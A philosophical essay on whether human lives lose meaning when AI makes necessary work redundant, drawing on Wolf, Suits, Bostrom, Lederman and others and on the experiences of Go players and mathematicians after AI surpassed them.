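Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to weaken the first three. It makes the products of human work less valuable, it reduces the commitment workers need to make or directs it towards arbitrary ends, and it can cut the causal connection between workers and valuable products. They call the resulting loss of opportunities an *achievement gap*. It can arise when AI takes over a whole job or only some of its tasks. In the second case, people may supervise the machines, maintain them, or simply follow their instructions, like an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route chosen by an algorithm and doesn't dare to depart from it.

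When the rival beats Ruth to the treatment, she may meet the conditions about cost and voluntariness, but she has made no causal contribution to saving anyone. When she is merely replaceable, she seems to meet all four conditions, because she has caused something valuable through hard work that she chose to do. Being replaceable prevents achievement only if it lowers the value of what a person produces, and it isn't obvious how to measure that value. The treatment is worth 1,000 lives compared with no treatment, but nothing compared with what the rival would have released. So the first condition leaves open whether achievement requires making a difference or only causing a valuable result.

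Scripter accepts the theory of achievement but thinks Danaher and Nyholm's argument is ambiguous. It could mean that automation removes some opportunities for achievement at work, or, more strongly, that it leaves fewer opportunities overall. The weaker claim might be true without giving us much to worry about, because people may gain as much elsewhere. The stronger claim requires a further premise, that automation will eliminate more jobs and tasks that allow achievement than it creates. Scripter argues that Danaher and Nyholm haven't given enough support for this premise, which depends partly on economic predictions that economists disagree about.

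He adds that automation can create opportunities for achievement, and calls two kinds of gain "achievement spread" and "achievement swaps". An engineer who no longer has to do routine calculations might design better bridges, and someone who never learned to program might use AI to build a tool that her clinic needs. Nyholm and Rüther suggest that if we see AI as an extension of our agency, what we accomplish through it might also add meaning to our lives. That seems right when a person supplies the idea and much of the judgement, but less so when she only asks for a result.

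Scripter also finds warehouse work an odd example of a threatened achievement. He agrees that something is wrong when workers become subservient to an algorithm, but thinks the problem is their lack of autonomy. This seems the better explanation, since a worker who chose her own route through the warehouse would have more control over her day but would not necessarily achieve much more.

His reply is convincing about the present and the near future, when people and machines share the work. It has less force against the worry about contented dependence, which assumes that no new necessary jobs make up for the old ones. That assumption makes the strong version true of necessary work. Any compensating gains would have to come from activities that nobody needs, which the argument doesn't cover because Scripter follows Danaher and Nyholm in considering only paid work.

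Scripter mentions a related argument by Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who think full automation would also create "striving gaps". If AI produces all the valuable results, people can no longer rationally intend to bring those results about. Knell and Rüther argue that effort needs a point, so even if effort matters more than achievement, people couldn't solve the problem just by continuing to make the effort. Similarly, a person can push against a door that is already open, but she can't sensibly try to open it.

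### Whether it is selfish to want to be needed

Suppose a researcher says she is sorry an AI cured cancer before she could. A critic may say that if she really cared about the patients, she would be delighted. Wolf's account of acting from love seems to support the critic. Wolf says she struggles with an article because she wants the argument to be sound and the writing to be clear, and not only for her own sake. If that motive gives life meaning, a person who has it should welcome a sound argument or an effective cure from any source. The researcher's regret at being unnecessary must then come from something she wants for herself.

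Thomas, in *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, develops this thought into a criticism of Wolf. In "The Meanings of Lives", Wolf asks why anyone ought to care about meaning, given that a meaningful life may be neither happier nor morally better. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, she answers that a life devoted entirely to one's own satisfaction doesn't fit the facts, because each of us is one tiny part of the universe and our own satisfaction doesn't matter very much in it. Living as if nothing else mattered is a mistake, rather like treating other people's pain as if it weren't real. Wolf thinks living this way is bad for a person even if she doesn't want meaning.

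Thomas replies that this explains why we should want good things to happen, but not why we should want to bring them about ourselves. He imagines two scientists, Andy and Beth, who each have a plan for curing cancer. Either plan would work, but there is enough money for only one, and whoever doesn't get it will end up with no significant achievements. Beth wants only to relieve suffering, so she doesn't mind which of them gets the money. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he wants to be the one who gets it. If Beth's cure would be cheaper and more effective, she will want the money for the patients' sake, but Andy will still want it for himself.

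Beth has exactly the concern for others that Wolf describes, but she doesn't desire a meaningful life. Andy does, and this desire leads him to prefer the worse cure. Thomas concludes that the desire is self-interested and compares it to a kind of love he calls selfish. In his example, Chris loves someone who would be better off with a rival, and steps aside. Drew is in the same position, but does all he can to make his beloved happy in the hope that she will choose him, so his efforts, though real, are ultimately for his own sake.

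Andy's preference for the worse cure looks indefensible, but Thomas stipulates that Andy wants nothing except a meaningful life, and few researchers are like that. A more typical researcher would want the patients to have the best cure available and, if they got it, would also like to have found it. This second wish would harm nobody if she were replaceable, and she would give it up if she were outmatched, as Ruth should have done if she had known that 200 people would die because of her success. After an AI had found the cure, she could be glad about it and also sad that she had no part in it, just as Chris may be happy for the person he loves and miserable when he gets home.

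Wanting to be the one who does something for a person is also often part of loving them. It would be strange if a father teaching his daughter to swim didn't care whether he or an equally good instructor taught her. His daughter may care too, because she wants his company as well as the ability to swim. This reply helps parents and friends more than it helps scientists, because a cancer patient has no similar wish that a particular person, or any person at all, should have discovered the treatment.

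Even if the regret is only for oneself, the loss may be real. A violinist who loses a finger while pulling a child out of a machine has lost something important to her, and she can know this without wishing she had left the child there. The objection from love shows that nobody should delay a cure to remain necessary, but it leaves open whether people who have become unnecessary have lost something.

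The objection may cause trouble for the welfarist who relies on it. The more self-interested Andy's wish for a meaningful life is, the more natural it is to count its frustration as a loss of welfare, as desire theories do. A hedonist can still deny that he is worse off, but that denial relies on hedonism, not on what love requires.

Beth is a harder case for critics of contented dependence. If an AI cures cancer, she gets all she wanted. On Wolf's early view, her life may still lack meaning, and this would be bad for her even though she doesn't mind. But Wolf held this view because she thought a person should live in keeping with her own small place in the universe. Beth already does this, since she doesn't think the cure would matter more if she had found it herself.

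Thomas also suggests that people want meaning for themselves because they are frightened that death will remove them from the world, so they try to leave something of themselves behind in their children, works and other achievements. He considers a simpler explanation too, that people want lives they can be proud of. Fear of death can't be the full explanation, since many people enjoy being useful without thinking about what will outlast them. But if it is even part of the explanation, Andy wants to leave something in the world that came from him, and he could do that without being necessary. He could leave behind a novel even if an AI could have written a better one, though not a cure that an AI had already found.

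The man who spends his days on the beach eating peaches wants neither kind of legacy. Wolf could say that he lives as if only his own satisfaction mattered. That criticism would be fair if people nearby were ill and he could help them. But in contented dependence they are well, and he may be sincerely glad of it. If he started looking for a cure that everyone already had, he would be no more attentive to their needs than he is now.

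## A world without necessary work, and the sources of meaning that remain

The man on the beach has no reason to look for a cure that everyone already has, but he could learn the cello, join a chess club, study physics or raise a family. If these activities can give a life as much meaning as necessary work did, contented dependence removes one source of meaning and leaves people more time for the others. The value of those other sources depends partly on how much AI can do for people outside their jobs.

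### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways AI could make human work unnecessary. Under shallow redundancy, machines do the paid work, but people still have to do some things for themselves, such as exercising to get fit or studying to learn Greek. Under deep redundancy, these efforts become unnecessary too, because tiny robots condition people's muscles while they sleep and an AI edits their brains to add new knowledge. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" because human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Older utopias rarely went so far. In most of them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out, people still fall ill and die, but everyone has good health care.

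People could live in contented dependence on AI with only shallow redundancy, in which human labor is no longer needed. They would still have practical reasons to exercise and study, though nobody else would depend on the results.

Even deep redundancy doesn't extend to projects whose goal includes doing the thing yourself. A machine could carry a woman to the top of Everest, but it couldn't make it true that she had climbed it. If she wants to have climbed it, she has to climb it herself. Similarly, if you promised to sing at a friend's wedding, a machine can't keep that promise for you. But a project can escape redundancy in this way and still be worthless, as it would be if Sisyphus wanted to have rolled his stone uphill himself.

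### Games and Suits's utopia

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as the ball's being in the hole
- the means that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club
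- rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole
- the players' acceptance of these rules just because they make the game possible

Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude, from a Latin word for play. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he says that adding needless obstacles is irrational except in games, where it is essential. A surgeon who tied one hand behind her back would needlessly endanger her patients, but a golfer has to move the ball with a club, because carrying it to the hole wouldn't be golf.

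The definition covers more than we usually call games. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman applies it to Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions to the South Pole. He prefers to call the activities it covers "artificial projects".

Suits's book is a dialogue between Aesop's Grasshopper and former ants. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* describes people in the Grasshopper's Utopia as doing everything voluntarily and for its own sake. John Danaher, who helped develop the idea of an achievement gap, explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that they would have nothing left to do but play games, because nobody needs to overcome any obstacle and people face only the ones they choose. They may enjoy the games, but nothing of value depends on whether they win.

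Suits concludes that playing games is a central part of the ideal of human existence. This is understandable, because if hospitals matter for keeping people alive to do other things, some of those things must be worth staying alive for, and we would see what they are in a world that needed no hospitals. But they would surely include more than games, since people listening to Schubert or talking with an old friend aren't trying to overcome an obstacle.

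Suits also saw that some people would want more than games. One of his Utopians, John Striver, wants to work, and his boredom leads to Utopia's collapse. Contented dependence rules out boredom, but Striver might lack something even if he were cheerful. Suppose he wants to build houses. He can build one by hand, as a game, and probably enjoy it. But if he wants to give people somewhere to live, he can't do that through a game, because they all have homes already.

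### Whether an invented goal can be worth pursuing

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher proposes something like Suits's Utopia for the real world. He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end. He considers merging people with machines to keep them productive, but finds this unattractive, mainly because they would remain tied to employment. He prefers what he calls a utopia of games. He also calls it virtual, because the stakes are trivial and the players know this. It need not involve computers, and chess and sport would count.

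Danaher admits that people would no longer contribute much to the good, the true or the beautiful, and thinks we should accept that. Games would still let people plan, make decisions, show ingenuity, and be brave, generous and fair.

Knell and Rüther, who argued that effort needs a point, reply that all this might make people's lives go well without giving them meaning. Players produce nothing of great value, and since they know this, they can't rationally try to. To show that overcoming an artificial obstacle isn't enough for meaning, they change the story of Sisyphus so that the gods make the stone roll back down a million times and then let it stay at the top on the next attempt. Sisyphus now has a huge artificial obstacle and a goal he can reach, but Knell and Rüther doubt that this makes his task meaningful.

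They are probably right about Sisyphus. But he isn't playing a game as Suits defines it, because the gods force him to roll the stone. The task is also mechanical, and his millionth climb takes no more skill than his first. A runner in a 10,000-metre race is a better test. She runs 25 laps and finishes where she started, so the point can't be to get to the finishing line. Yet Wolf counts efforts to achieve excellence as a runner among worthy projects, so their worth must come from how well the runner runs. Danaher makes a related point, drawing on Thomas Hurka, who finds value in reaching a goal through many complex steps. An invented goal can give a player something to organise her skill around, even if the goal itself is trivial.

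This doesn't make every game worth playing. Memorising a telephone directory is very difficult, but it would be a poor use of a life. Chess is more worthwhile because it calls for imagination and judgement, and people who understand it can find beauty in it. If so, Danaher concedes too much when he says games contribute nothing of great value to the beautiful.

Wolf's examples suggest that she would distinguish between games in this way. She counts the cello, running, cabinetmaking and pastry as worthy pursuits, and thinks basketball has value whether or not a given person likes it. But she denies that doing "endless crossword puzzles" makes a person's life meaningful, even if the person loves doing them, and says much the same about sudoku. It isn't obvious why solving puzzles should be worse than running round a track. Perhaps she is thinking of someone who solves one puzzle after another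 to pass the time. A solver who worked for years to improve, composed puzzles for other people, and belonged to a club that discussed them would be hard to distinguish from the runner. It seems more reasonable to accept that crosswords can be a worthy pursuit than to exclude running.

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets out "five rings of defence" against futility. One is artificial purpose, as when people find meaning in climbing Everest although nobody needs to. People might also enhance their minds to better appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics. Their relationships might give them things to do, such as caring for someone they love or making a gift by hand.

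Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complains that the book surveys possible answers about purpose and meaning instead of making specific predictions. The survey is more useful than the complaint suggests, because Bostrom's defences protect different things. New experiences could make people happier, and artificial purposes would give them something to aim at. But some clear purposes, such as counting every pebble on the beach, aren't worth having. A critic could accept Bostrom's defences and still ask which artificial purposes have objective worth.

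### Modest projects when greater ones are gone

Under Wolf's proportionality condition, whether a project is worth a person's time depends partly on what else she could be doing. So it might seem that chess becomes worth devoting a life to once the greater projects are gone.

This is only half right. Suppose a year of nursing adds 10 units of meaning to a woman's life and a year of chess adds 4. If she chooses chess, she gives up 6 units. Then AI makes nursing redundant, and a year of it adds only 3 units because her patients would recover without her. Chess is now the better choice, and nobody can accuse her of wasting her time, but it still adds only 4 units. Losing better alternatives can make a modest project reasonable without making it more valuable.

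The comparison also still counts against some ways of living. Time spent on sudoku could go to music, friendship or the study of history as well as to nursing, and AI doesn't threaten all of these equally. Someone who lived in contented dependence and solved sudokus all day would still be passing up better things. But people would have much more time, so a modest hobby would take less away from other activities. Wolf calls it perfectly reasonable to do a sudoku once in a while, and a person with no job could do one every morning and still have most of the day left for her friends or the cello.

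The list of worthy projects can also change. Wolf expects human ingenuity to produce new kinds of value, as it has in the arts, and allows that old kinds may atrophy. Nobody could have devoted himself to basketball before James Naismith invented it in 1891. Wolf also points out that many people now lack opportunities for meaning because poverty or politics denies them the freedom or leisure to explore what they might love. A population with unlimited leisure might develop sports, crafts and musical traditions that we can't imagine. Some of these might be more worthwhile than chess, but they wouldn't replace what was distinctive about nursing, which was that it helped patients get better.

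### Understanding and appreciation

Knell and Rüther think philosophers have paid too much attention to producing things. They doubt that everyone could spend their free time on research or art, since nobody could keep up with all the papers and most artists would have no audience. So they propose that people can also gain meaning by understanding what others have discovered or created, for instance by studying a science, reading great novels, or listening closely to a symphony.

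Finding an audience may be less of a problem than some suggest. If everyone wrote one novel every ten years and read twenty novels a year, the average novel would have 200 readers. If AI wrote nine of every ten novels people read, the average human-written novel would still have 20. A writer with 20 readers won't become famous, but she may know them all, and they may care about her book partly because she wrote it.

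Knell and Rüther give three reasons for thinking that understanding can add meaning to a life. First, most people regard serious study as worthwhile in itself and would rank it above trivial games. Second, the emphasis on striving comes partly from modern Western culture and Protestant ethics, whereas Aristotle valued contemplation highly. Third, understanding is never purely passive, since it can take great effort to follow a theory or to hear what is happening in a piece of music.

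The last reason is the most persuasive, and it brings them closer to Wolf than they suppose. Wolf requires active engagement. Playing a symphony in the background while cooking doesn't meet that requirement, but learning to follow the score, comparing performances and taking one's daughter to hear the piece probably does. Knell and Rüther leave open whether the life of such a listener has as much meaning as a composer's. Metz would say it doesn't, since he ranks making an advance above understanding one.

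An AI's work might also be too difficult for people to understand. Lederman shares Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Lederman can't follow every detail of today's best research, but he understands enough to feel that he has a small part in a common effort, and he expects to lose that feeling. People could still study everything humans have discovered so far, which is more than anyone can learn in a lifetime. But this would be like studying ancient astronomy today, which may teach someone a great deal without bringing them any closer to what astronomers are now doing.

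Knell and Rüther admit that their proposal wouldn't help everyone equally, because some people have little interest in art or science. This is a serious weakness. A bus driver who is bored by museums can now find meaning in getting people to work on time. If her job disappears, other people's enjoyment of art won't help her much. Better education might interest her children in painting, as Knell and Rüther hope, but it would be odd to tell her that her life lacks meaning until she learns to enjoy art or science. She might find more meaning in her family and friends.

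### Caring for a particular person

Bostrom suggests that loving parents might one day leave child-rearing to machines. As Lederman describes the argument, a robot could teach a child better than the parents could and would never lose patience, so parents who would snap at their child would be selfish to interfere.

Lederman isn't sure this is right. He thinks much care work meets small needs, unlike curing a fatal disease, and that the value of helping each other might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. This seems plausible for most families. A child whose father occasionally burns the dinner and loses his temper isn't badly off. The case for the robot would be much stronger if the father were violent, but then he wouldn't be a good example of loving care.

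Lederman's reply treats care as a service that parents provide slightly worse than machines, but care is often good partly because of who provides it. Wolf describes visiting a friend in hospital to keep him company, or just to show him that he has friends who care. A robot might be better company, but if her friend wants a visit from Wolf, only she can give him that, however good the hospital is. Her visit is therefore not redundant, and unlike Sisyphus's rolling, it does some good for someone besides herself.

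Her visit would lose some of its point if the friend stopped wanting it. People in contented dependence can have real friends, but nothing in the stipulation prevents them from coming to prefer companions designed to suit them. If a woman's old friends all preferred such companions, they would no longer want her, which is probably worse than being redundant. Nyholm and Rüther consider whether some AI systems could be a kind of person, in which case relationships with them might also add meaning to a life, though they note that most AI researchers are highly sceptical.

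Friends would also have fewer occasions to help each other. Wolf mentions risking her back to get a friend's sofa down two flights of stairs. If a robot carried the sofa, her help would only hinder it. People often show love by taking on trouble for someone else, which would be harder if nobody had any trouble. Yet we don't usually think less of a friendship because both friends have been healthy and well off. Such friends can still listen to each other, remember things together, and keep promises that nobody else can keep for them.

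Knell and Rüther go further and argue that machines can't fully take over nursing, childcare, therapy and teaching unless they become conscious and capable of empathy. They would expand these professions and share out the work, so that anyone who wanted to could do a few paid hours. Contented dependence rules this out because, in that scenario, AI does everything necessary. But if patients need attention from another human being, and not just from something that behaves like one, AI can't do everything necessary. The scenario is then possible only if friends and families provide all the human attention people need, without anyone having to do so as a job. Family life would then keep much of its present importance.

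### Whether other goods can make up for the loss

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life to be "meaningless without hunting" and might have thought our well-fed society had no purpose. Lederman quotes this remark alongside a similar one by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman expects future jobs to look fake to us, just as our jobs would look fake to a subsistence farmer, but he has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

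Amodei is right that people are bad at predicting where their descendants will find meaning. Hunting also kept part of its value after most people stopped needing it for food, and some still hunt and fish for the skill, the company and the time outdoors. But when most people gave up hunting, they took up farming and later medicine and engineering, and others depended on this work just as much. The history therefore shows that people can do without any one kind of necessary work, but not that they can do without all of it. Altman's prediction is about whether people will feel their work is meaningful, so it could come true even if the future jobs had no worth.

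The hunter might also have been right that humanity has lost something. Our not missing it is little evidence against this, since we never had it. Such a loss wouldn't show that our lives are worse overall, because we have antibiotics and libraries, and few of us would trade them for the hunt.

Lederman reaches a similar conclusion about the end of work, although the prospect fills him with dread. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of the great prizes of life. Scott reached the South Pole a month after Amundsen and was devastated that he wasn't first. If AI gets to every new idea before we do, all future thinkers will be in Scott's position. Lederman used to be drawn to the view that this would be an irreparable loss. He now thinks a discovery's value lies in what it brings about. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't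 think Fleming's life was any worse, because his discovery was the one that saved people.

The example shows that being first isn't important in itself, but it is less comforting for people whom AI has beaten. The alien's penicillin never reached us, so Fleming still made a difference. If the alien had delivered it to every hospital on earth before Fleming was born, we wouldn't admire Fleming for saving millions of lives.

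Lederman accepts that work is good in itself when it meets other people's important needs, and that the end of such work would be a loss. But he thinks love, friendship and new works of art could be worth more than what we lost. He also thinks most work is unpleasant, as shown by the popularity of the "lying flat" movement among overworked young people in China. And he sees something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives us of the chance to be heroes.

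He compares his grief to what people might feel about the dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and dried chestnuts that have been seasoned and boiled. Every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up and no longer speak the dialect. Even the old don't want to go back fifty years, when people couldn't be sure of a meal, but it still makes sense to grieve.

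The comparison shows that one can make up for a loss without replacing what was lost. Regular meals are worth more than a dialect, but they aren't a substitute for it. Similarly, a long and healthy life among friends may be better overall than a nurse's life in a world with disease, and still lack the meaning that comes from restoring people to health. So a critic of contented dependence can accept nearly everything Lederman says about the total value of such a life, because she needs to claim only that it would contain less meaning.

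To deny even this, one has to show that the other goods can provide as much meaning as necessary work does. Love is the most promising candidate, but people already love their families while doing necessary work, so the extra time together would have to add enough meaning to replace what they lost by giving up that work. This may happen in families whose members now hardly see each other. It is less likely for a surgeon who already gets home in time for dinner.

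Lederman adds that he and his parents wouldn't know how to be proud of lives filled with family, art and games, which he attributes to how they grew up. That may well explain the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken. Upbringing also explains why most of us hate cruelty. Anyone who dismisses pride in being useful has to give a reason to think that it, unlike the hatred of cruelty, no longer responds to anything of value.

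He also says that machines cannot take over the job of making ourselves into the people we want to be. A person can work for years on becoming patient or funny, and this may be a kind of artistic achievement. Wolf would worry that someone who worked only on herself was too self-absorbed to find much meaning. The worry is fair if she spends her days refining her wardrobe, but someone who becomes more patient does so partly for the people she lives with.

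### Why people can't simply exchange one source of meaning for another

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) is less willing to console people by pointing to hobbies and families. He grants that work need not be a source of meaning and that other good sources exist, perhaps better ones. But he argues that their existence doesn't help a person who can't make use of them.

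Scripter's first reason is that where nearly everyone works, a job gives people a way to contribute and a respectable place among others. Someone who loses her job while her neighbours keep theirs loses both, and a hobby such as painting can't replace them. His second reason is that the meaning in a person's life often comes from a project or identity she has built up over many years. Here he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that people have "ground projects" that give them reasons to go on living.

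Scripter considers what would happen if self-driving lorries suddenly replaced truckers. A man of 55 who has always thought of himself as a trucker and loves life on the road might be offered a place in a choir. Singing may be as worthwhile as driving, and the choir may be glad to have him, but he can't simply decide to care about it. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, and Wolf makes the same point in a footnote, saying that one can't find something engaging at will. Scripter thinks AI makes the problem worse because it may remove a source of meaning suddenly, which he calls a "meaning whack", and may remove every instance of it, which he calls a "meaning wipe". A trucker whose firm closes can drive for another, but not if nobody needs drivers. A basic income would pay his bills but wouldn't replace the meaning he found in driving.

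This convincingly explains why many people would suffer during the change to a world without work, and it is a good reason to make the change slowly. It supports a weaker conclusion about contented dependence, as Scripter recognises by limiting his argument to the transition. The trucker's granddaughter never wanted to drive a truck. If she has sung in choirs since she was six, singing may be as much a part of her identity as driving was of his. The theory that explains his loss would then imply that her life isn't missing anything. Scripter allows that one could add a requirement of objective worth, but then her life would have less meaning only if singing had less objective worth than his work did, not because of her history.

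The trucker's loss might not be permanent, since people do recover from losing a vocation, and some come to love things they took up reluctantly. Scripter doesn't deny this, but he says that recovery takes time and effort and that some people never manage it. If the trucker did come to love singing, he would have a new source of meaning, but gaining it would be unlike exchanging one truck for another, because he would have spent years becoming someone for whom singing mattered.

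His granddaughter's generation would be safe from this kind of loss only if AI stopped changing what people could usefully do. Suppose AI took people from shallow to deep redundancy during the granddaughter's lifetime. A friend of hers who had spent thirty years learning ancient Greek might find that anyone could acquire it overnight. The friend could go on studying, as people still walk up mountains that have a cable car. She had begun because learning Greek was the only way to read Homer in the original, but she would now be learning it as a kind of game.

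## Go players and mathematicians after machines surpassed them

Go players and mathematicians have lived through real versions of the imaginary case in which people learn Greek as a kind of game after anyone can acquire it overnight. Computers have been far stronger than the best human Go players for nearly a decade, and in 2026 AI systems began solving large numbers of problems that mathematicians had been working on for years.

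### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2016, Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 world titles, played five games against AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, and lost all but the fourth. The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019) calls him the only person to have won a game against AlphaGo, and adds that a later, self-taught version beat its predecessor 100 games to none.

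Lee retired in 2019, at 36. He had started playing at five and turned professional at 12. ITPro's *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI* quotes him explaining that he would not be at the top "even if I become the number one through frantic efforts".

Five years later, Lee Sedol told the New York Times that "losing to A.I., in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing," according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. He had seen Go as an art form and an extension of his personality. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing, and he thought that much of people's old awe of creativity and originality had vanished. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports another interview that year, in which he said that AlphaGo's play had none of the usual rhythm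 of a game and that learning Go from AI felt like looking at the answer sheet.

Until 2016 the best human Go player was also the best Go player of any kind, so Lee could aim at both without asking which he cared about. After AlphaGo he could only hope to be the best human, and that wasn't enough for him. No sprinter retires because cars are faster, since sprinters were never the fastest things on the road. A child who takes up Go today likewise has no hope of being the best player of any kind to lose, so this part of Lee's loss, like the trucker's, may not pass to the next generation.

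His remark about the answer sheet describes something more lasting. Go players compete with each other, but they also try to find out which moves are best, and the answer doesn't depend on who is playing. Machines are now ahead in that inquiry. A professional who found a strong new opening used to teach other players something, but now they will probably learn it from a program first. Players can still work out why the program's move is good, and they may well improve faster with an answer sheet than without one.

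The contest has fared better, at least in chess, where machines overtook people earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Magnus Carlsen still became famous as world champion after first winning the title in 2013, when programs were already much stronger than he was. Chess could survive as a contest because tournaments can ban players from consulting programs, and the ban deprives nobody of anything they need.

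Spectators also care who chose the moves. In an interview with Big Think, Sven Nyholm recalls the DeepMind employee who sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. The employee didn't need to understand the program's strategy, and nobody thinks of him as a champion. Nyholm expects more and more people to do tasks like this, where AI supplies the intelligence. He borrows the political theorist Rob Goodman's distinction between outcome goods, such as a finished painting, and process goods, such as the act of painting it, and suggests that AI threatens process goods most.

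Go players have little reason to stop playing, because nobody wants a game to be over the way a patient wants her operation to be over.

Lee's story is weak evidence about how ordinary players fared. Most of them never hoped to be the best in the world, so they had little to lose when AlphaGo beat the top players. Strong figures for participation and quality of play would show that people still want to play and are getting better at it, which would reassure a subjectivist. Those figures wouldn't settle Wolf's further question of whether the game is worth the time people give it, but there is a good case that it is, for the same reasons as with chess.

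### What AI had done in mathematics by the end of 2026

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them.

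According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026. In September, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. That month, the research organisation Epoch AI declared that the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of test problems for AI, was saturated.

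On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that they covered 372 groups of results and that OpenAI claimed to have solved, or made significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. According to Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku*, about a third of the results prove widely known conjectures, another third matter to particular fields, and the rest are minor results or variants.

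Not all of this work is reliable. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that about 300 of the results have been formalised, or rewritten in code that lets a computer check every step. The Economist, as quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), found such code with only 127 of the papers. One figure counts results and the other counts papers, and they are hard to reconcile. Mathematicians have found nonsensical explanations and results that others had already proved, and OpenAI has retracted or corrected several papers. The release is probably still a very large advance, but it may take years to establish how large.

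The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the checkers also confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis itself, not an easier statement. On November 22, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least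 two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The two releases are different kinds of evidence about whether AI makes mathematicians redundant. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann Hypothesis for years and steered Claude towards the proof, so the result doesn't show that Claude could have managed without him. According to *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, OpenAI says it produced the October results by giving a model simple prompts on some 4,000 open problems. That comes much closer to making the mathematicians who had been working on those problems unnecessary.

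### What mathematicians say they have lost

Hugo Duminil-Copin won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2022. The October release answered 16 of the questions he had been working on. He said that he cried that night and woke his daughter, and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research. A reader quoted in Jagran Josh's *'Annihilated My Research Area'* pointed out that he obviously isn't losing his job. His distress is therefore better evidence about meaning than a laid-off worker's, which could also come from losing an income.

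More than a hundred mathematicians wrote testimonies for a blog called Proofs and Prompts, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes several of them. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture with a group that was making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, then having a rich company blow up the site, hand over the bones and drive away. Alain Valette said that the questions that had guided 46 years of his career were gone. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she was grieving over the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her percolation problem, rather than over the answer.

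Many of the complaints are about the companies giving little warning, citing other people's work poorly and publishing papers that were hard to read. These may be serious wrongs, but a considerate company could avoid them, and contented dependence would involve none of them.

Another common complaint is that the new proofs don't help anyone understand mathematics. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, in which they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University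 says that mathematics is about asking why things are true, and that the proof doesn't answer that at all.

If the point of mathematics is understanding, mathematicians are not yet redundant, because somebody still has to read the proofs, find the ideas in them and explain them to everyone else. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the Riemann proof soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, or to 76,000 in its most compressed form, and that some Fields medallists are starting to understand it.

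This consolation depends on AI being bad at explaining. Alpöge called Claude's attempt to put the proof into words an "unreadable travesty" of slop. A later system might write a textbook that any good graduate student could follow, with every idea motivated and every connection to older work pointed out. People would then understand more mathematics than ever, and mathematics would serve the purpose the medallists gave it in their letter. People would still have to understand each proof for themselves. But Metz thinks that understanding a discovery gives a life less meaning than making one, and many who wrote to the blog evidently feel the same way.

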